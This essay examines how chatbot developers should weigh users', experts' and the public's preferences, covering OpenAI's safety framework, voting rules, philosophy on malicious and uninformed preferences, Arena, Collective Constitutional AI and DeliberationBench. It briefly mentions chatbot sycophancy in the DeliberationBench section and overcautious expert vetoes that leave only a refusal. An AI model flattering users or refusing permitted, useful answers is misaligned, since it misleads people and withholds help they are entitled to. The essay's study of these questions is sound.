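The most severe risks have stricter rules. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. The experts are a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, overseen by a board committee.

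OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach, and published another document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the evidence behind its risk assessments, including model tests, outside research, internal and external experts, monitoring after release, and investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI uses this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be, so an expert's opinion contributes to the estimate but has no fixed number of votes.

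The estimates cover cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Bad advice about blood pressure tablets falls outside these categories, so preventing it depends on the less formal review of a model's behaviour. OpenAI has since overhauled its safety controls, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, so parts of the 2025 process may have changed.

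### What each procedure assumes

| Procedure | What it assumes | Whom it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One equal pool | Every ballot deserves the same weight | The largest group | Hired voters can swing a close contest |
| One vote per source | Every source deserves equal power | Small sources | One adversary can count as much as 100 users |
| Weighted reward models | Scores from different sources are comparable | The sources with the most weight | A new signal weakens an important old one |
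| Expert veto, then users' choice | Experts block only real dangers | Users who can't check the facts | Overcautious experts leave only a refusal |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Every group has a legitimate claim | Groups with unusual preferences | Training turns towards an adversary |
| Proportional answers | Different people can safely get different answers | Minorities with a clear favourite | Some patients get bad advice by chance |
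| Jury learning | The developer knows who should judge, and the model predicts them well | Groups with seats | Whoever assigns the seats can steer the verdict |
| Robust lottery | The developer has identified the right groups | Groups that the pooled vote would ignore | An adversary that counts as a group gets a share |
| Routing | Software can tell what a question depends on | Users who need an expert's check | Medical questions that look harmless go to the wrong judges |

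## When may some people's preferences be discounted or overruled?

A developer makes a moral choice when it gives the capsule company's ballots a weight of zero or lets doctors strike out the flattering answer, and no aggregation rule can settle that choice. The company could object that its wishes are as real as anyone's, and the 51 users who preferred the flattering answer could point out that they were the majority.

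### Does a wish to hurt someone count?

A man asks a chatbot to write an anonymous letter accusing a colleague of theft. She has stolen nothing, but he would enjoy seeing her humiliated.

Classical utilitarianism judges an action by the total satisfaction it produces, so his enjoyment counts like any other. On this view, the chatbot should still refuse, because she would lose far more than he would gain. But that could change if enough other people would also enjoy her disgrace. If she would lose 1,000 times as much as each of them would gain, the total gain to an online forum of 5,000 people who dislike her would be five times her loss.

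*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) reviews the long dispute over such cases. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that it can't bear the presence of a small minority, and asked whether its discomfort should count at all. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that critics rely on unrealistic cases, because no real persecutor's desire is intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that even mild desires can outweigh that suffering if there are enough persecutors and few enough victims. The internet makes such ratios easy to reach, so Hare's reply is weaker for chatbots than for the cases he had in mind.

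John Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, proposed in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) to leave sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum of preferences. He reasoned that we count other people's satisfactions out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards a man doesn't commit us to helping him hurt someone else. On this view, neither the letter-writer's enjoyment nor the forum members' counts, but the letter-writer's other preferences keep their full weight.

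The exclusion covers fewer preferences than it seems to. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes such preferences as a willingness to make others worse off even if that leaves oneself worse off too, and distinguishes this from punishing someone for breaking a social norm. The capsule company doesn't fit this description, because it wants to sell capsules and doesn't mind if the patients who buy them are healthy. The man wouldn't fit it either if he wanted his colleague's job rather than her humiliation. Harsanyi's rule would count both wishes, and the case against satisfying them would rest on how much the victims stand to lose.

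So malice can't be the reason for giving the company's ballots a weight of zero. A better reason is that they don't answer the developer's question. The company's lost sales may still count as a cost when the developer decides what to do, but a few dollars of profit per customer matter little compared with a higher risk of stroke.

### Filtering wishes or filtering results

Goodin's *Laundering preferences* (1986) starts from the problem that someone who looks only at preference satisfaction can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging that person's sadism. Laundering means removing the objectionable preferences before adding up the rest. The alternative is to count every preference but forbid certain results, as a constitutional right does.

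To launder the man's preferences, a chatbot's developer has to know his motive, which the man can hide by claiming that his colleague is a thief. A ban on anonymous accusations doesn't require the developer to know anyone's motive, but it also turns away honest whistleblowers.

Deciding how much to launder preferences is also hard. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting any "external" preference, meaning a preference about what other people get. Discarding them all would exclude malicious preferences, but it would also exclude a parent's vote against chatbots giving crash diets to other people's children. Many judgements about AI behaviour are external, because the judge won't be the person reading the answer.

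Still, laundering resolves the conflict between Ann and Ben, whose rights over their own chats clashed with a preference they shared. If the rule counts only what each wants in their own conversations, the chatbot swears with Ben but not with Ann, and neither has a complaint. Chang prefers to let people waive their rights. Ann and Ben could then agree that the chatbot should swear only with Ann, which both originally preferred to its swearing only with Ben. The colleague in the theft case would never waive her rights, so Chang's solution protects her too.

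### Rules that reward cruelty

Some rules for combining preferences give hostile wishes extra power. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers a future AI, far more powerful than a chatbot, that does what billions of people collectively want, and examines several ways of working out what that is.

Majority rule lets a majority's mild preference override serious harm to a minority. If 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer, any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner will choose the outcome in which the 49% suffer. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cares won't risk a civil war over it, but a powerful AI could remove that risk. Chatbots already face a weaker version of this problem, because majority rule can rank a joke about a minority first however much it hurts them.

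Another approach adds up everyone's ratings after rescaling them so that each person's have the same spread. This gives enormous power to anyone fixated on a single outcome, even though it seems like a sensible way to stop exaggeration. If there are a million possible outcomes and Bob rates one of them 1 and the rest 0, his ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.001. An ordinary person who rates half of them 1 and half 0 has a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing each person's ratings by their standard deviation turns Bob's 1 into about 1,000 and the ordinary person's into 2, so Bob can cancel out about 500 such people who all rate his favourite outcome 0.

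The third approach uses bargaining. Everyone has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate knowing that if they fail to agree, one of them will be drawn at random to decide. Suppose one of 100 people, Bill, wants everybody else to suffer, so there is a 1% chance that his delegate decides. If his plan would take 10 units of well-being from each of the others, each should be willing to give up as much as 0.1 units for his promise to drop it. If his plan were 100 times worse, each should be willing to give up as much as 10 units. Someone who wishes nobody harm can't get concessions this way, because they have no harmful plan to drop.

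Drawing one of the blood pressure ballots at random gave a hostile group influence in proportion to its size. If groups bargain under the threat of a random draw, the crueler a hostile group is, the more extra influence it gains. Limiting how much any outcome can count reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. If well-being can only range from 0 to 1, nobody should give up more than 0.01 of it to avoid a 1% risk of even the worst outcome.

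Cederborg also rejects a rule allowing only actions that leave nobody worse off, because among billions of people every action, including doing nothing, leaves someone worse off. He concludes that each person needs real influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. In the theft case, this would give the colleague a say that 5,000 strangers couldn't override. But a strict version would go too far, since it would let a corrupt official stop a chatbot from helping a journalist investigate him.

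### May people who know more overrule people who are more numerous?

The 51 users who like the flattering answer don't wish anyone harm, so none of these arguments gives a developer a reason to ignore them. The usual reason for discounting their preference is that they are mistaken.

The philosopher Jason Brennan (2016) argues in *Against Democracy* that people are entitled to competent decisions when the stakes are high. We wouldn't accept a verdict from jurors who had ignored the evidence, and he thinks badly informed voters have no better claim to decide. The remedies he considers include extra votes for people who pass a test, a veto for a council of experts, and a statistical estimate of how the public would vote if it were informed.

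The last of these is the least insulting to users, because it relies on their own preferences. Suppose 40 of the 100 users know that garlic capsules can't replace blood pressure tablets, and 34 of them prefer the frank answer. Only 15 of the other 60 prefer it, which brings the total to its 49 votes. If the 60 would vote like the 40 once they knew, the frank answer would win by 85 to 15. But the 40 may differ in other ways, such as having a doctor they can easily call, and the developer can adjust only for differences it has measured.

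In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2008) grants that some people know better than others but denies that this gives them authority over others. He argues that political authority needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Estlund is writing about laws, which people have to obey, whereas a patient can ignore a chatbot's warning or ask a different chatbot. His objection therefore has little force against the frank answer, and more against a refusal that every large AI company adopts.

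Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, makes a different case for the many in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that a large and varied group can be wiser than a few experts, because its members make different mistakes. One result she draws on is an identity from Scott Page's work on diversity:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of the guesses,

where the spread is the average squared distance from the group's mean. Here are two invented panels estimating a quantity whose true value is 100:

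| Panel | Guesses | Average individual squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 108, 110, 112 | 102.7 | 2.7 | 100 |
| Users | 70, 100, 136 | 732 | 728 | 4 |

The users are much less accurate individually but more accurate as a group. However, if they had guessed 30, 40 and 50, their squared error as a group would have been 3,600, because averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Landemore's argument also depends on people pooling what they know through discussion. The judges in an ordinary RLHF project never speak to one another, so her argument supports a citizens' assembly better than a collection of separate judgments.

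### Four kinds of disagreement

Brennan's argument is most convincing when people are wrong about the facts, and then it hardly requires overruling them. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi imagines Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for a medicine that doesn't work against it. That is Ron's actual preference, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the facts and made full use of them, is for a medicine that works. Giving a pharmacist's vote on a drug dose more weight than users' votes likewise respects what those users are trying to achieve.

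When there is **a risk to third parties**, neither users nor experts have the final say. Suppose people who have recently had seizures ask a chatbot whether they can drive to work. Neurologists can estimate the chance of another seizure, but they aren't trained to judge how much danger pedestrians should have to accept. A majority of users can't decide that either, because the pedestrians weren't asked. The wider public should decide, and it has usually done so already through driving laws.

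**A risk to the user alone** is where Estlund's objection is strongest. Harsanyi holds that even a drug user's true interests depend on that person's own considered judgement. He mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly. A patient who understands the danger of untreated high blood pressure may likewise accept it. But most people who write "Smart move, right?" probably haven't weighed the facts. The frank answer gives them the facts and leaves the decision with them, which is a better argument for it than the doctors' seniority. The refusal does neither. (The risk is also seldom confined to one person, since a patient may have children to support.)

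Brennan's argument is about competence, so it doesn't apply to matters of taste, such as how chatty the chatbot should be. For these, a setting that lets each user choose can often avoid overruling anyone.

### Who decides who is an expert?

Even where expertise should count, whoever chooses the experts gains much of the power the experts were meant to have. Suppose 60% of doctors would rank the frank answer first and 40% would rank the refusal first. A developer who handpicks a panel of five can get either result. Drawing five at random removes that control, but about 32% of such panels would have a majority for the refusal.

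Unusually, Arena infers which of its users are experts. In *LMArena's $1.7B Vision* (2026), an episode of the Latent Space podcast, co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos says that about a quarter of its users write software for a living. The company learns such things from surveys and from the questions people ask, though Angelopoulos warns that the surveys are subject to response bias. This method is cheap, but someone who asks sophisticated questions about cardiology could be a cardiologist, a worried patient or an employee of the capsule company.

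A licence is stronger evidence of competence, but it doesn't rule out conflicts of interest. A doctor who owns shares in the capsule company can still pass any medical test. Developers can require experts to disclose such interests, but developers have interests too. They might prefer doctors who favour refusals if they fear lawsuits, or doctors who don't if they want more users.

Honest, competent experts may also want different things from most people. Gu, Jeong and colleagues, in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analysed more than 100,000 side-by-side comparisons and found that people's professions strongly shape which models they prefer. Legal and medical professionals also ask a much higher share of difficult questions in their own fields than other people. A doctor may therefore prefer a precise technical answer that a patient couldn't follow. Estlund worries that an educated group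 may also share biases that nobody has identified and that balancing the panel by age, sex and income wouldn't remove.

### The founders' case against expert judges

Arena's founders think evaluation shouldn't be left to experts. When the company was still called LMArena, it said in a statement that evaluation "should be open to everyone, not just done in labs". It also said its voters include specialists whom labelling firms can't hire, and who vote out of interest rather than for pay. The founders also discussed the limits of expert-only benchmarks in an interview with one of their investors, *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025). According to ZDNet Korea, Angelopoulos has said that the world is turning against experts as the final judges of everything, and that people without a PhD can have valuable opinions.

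The second point is true, but it doesn't show that those opinions are reliable about drug doses. There was also a practical reason for relying on the public. ZDNet Korea quotes another founder, Ion Stoica, as saying that nearly all the experts they asked to evaluate models said they had no time.

Arena has a stake in this question because it sells evaluations built on users' votes. Hind (2025) argues in *Gaming the Arena* that a desire to capture attention drives the spread of such contests. Arena's voters are also not a representative sample of the public. Its developers expected them to be mostly AI enthusiasts and researchers, according to ZDNet Korea. Someone who rejects rule by experts as undemocratic should therefore also be uneasy about letting the website's visitors decide.

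### Experts inform, the public decides

Several projects have asked a broader public to set the rules and left the technical work to specialists. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Each participant voted on about 34 statements. The organisers used a form of bridging, scoring each statement by multiplying its levels of support in different opinion groups. A statement with 60% support in each of two groups scores 0.36, while one with 90% support in one group and 20% in the other scores 0.18.

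The organisers merged similar statements, turned them into a written constitution and trained a model on it. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. Compared with a similar model trained on the company's version, the public's model showed less social bias in nine categories and did about equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on public principles therefore needn't make a model less capable. The organisers didn't test whether the public would judge the model's answers better, and the staff who merged and translated the statements kept considerable influence.

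In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to contested prompts, and compared their choices with its existing rules, the Model Spec. It turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. This process can reveal where the company's rules differ from people's views, but the public could not require OpenAI to change them.

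Both projects mostly collected the opinions people already had. A deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, tries to find out what they would think after learning more:

1. The organisers question a random, representative sample of citizens.
2. They give the participants balanced briefing materials.
3. The participants discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another.
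4. The organisers ask the original questions again.

The experts answer questions but have no votes, so this meets Estlund's objection while taking Brennan's worry about ignorance seriously.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four such polls as a standard for judging how AI changes people's minds. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models. Three-quarters discussed one of 12 topics from the polls, which covered 65 proposals on taxes, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. The rest talked about travel.

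On average, the discussions moved opinions in similar directions to the polls, on both the political questions and those about AI. Conversations about travel didn't, so the effect came from discussing the issues rather than from using a chatbot. But the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer on a ten-point scale, and the chatbots didn't bring them closer. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot is less likely than a political opponent to tell people they are wrong, but they didn't test this.

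For anyone who ranks models, the most useful result may be that how much people enjoyed a conversation was a poor guide to its effect on their opinions. Participants rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most qualities, such as how compelling and enjoyable it was, but the six models' effects on opinions didn't differ significantly overall.

A match with the polls doesn't prove that a model's influence is good. A chatbot could push people in the same direction by misleading them, which is one reason Hewitt and colleagues advise against using the benchmark as a training target. A chatbot could also score lower because it gave better information than the poll did. The certification problem also applies here, because experts choose what goes into the briefing materials. Deliberation is also slow. The four polls involved 2,460 people for 65 proposals, while a developer may have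 to compare thousands of answers a week. Deliberation is therefore better suited to setting general policies, such as whether a chatbot should discuss medication at all, than to ranking individual replies.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that all these efforts to improve the votes aim at the wrong thing. People's preferences are often incomplete, change over time and result from deeper values that a ranking doesn't record. One patient may choose the frank answer because she values honesty and another because he fears a stroke, but a reward model learns the same score from both. When values can't be measured on a common scale, there may be no single score for the model to learn.

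They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects could agree on. A pharmacist, for example, has a duty to warn customers about a dangerous combination of drugs, even if 51% of customers would rather not hear about it. A chatbot with the same duty would give the frank answer however people voted, and it would refuse to write the false accusation without first weighing how much the forum would enjoy it.

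Harsanyi's use of informed preferences arguably solves much of this problem. It corrects for factual mistakes, and he also excludes preferences that come from compulsion or self-deception. But nobody can observe an informed preference directly, and informed people may still hold values that can't be traded against each other.

A stronger reply is that people disagree about roles too. Some want a chatbot to act like a pharmacist, others like a friend or a search engine, and a developer needs some way to choose between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour negotiation and agreement over adding up preferences, but a negotiation among millions of people will eventually need a vote. Anthropic's public constitution set out roughly the kind of standards they want, and its organisers still chose the principles by counting how many people agreed with each one.
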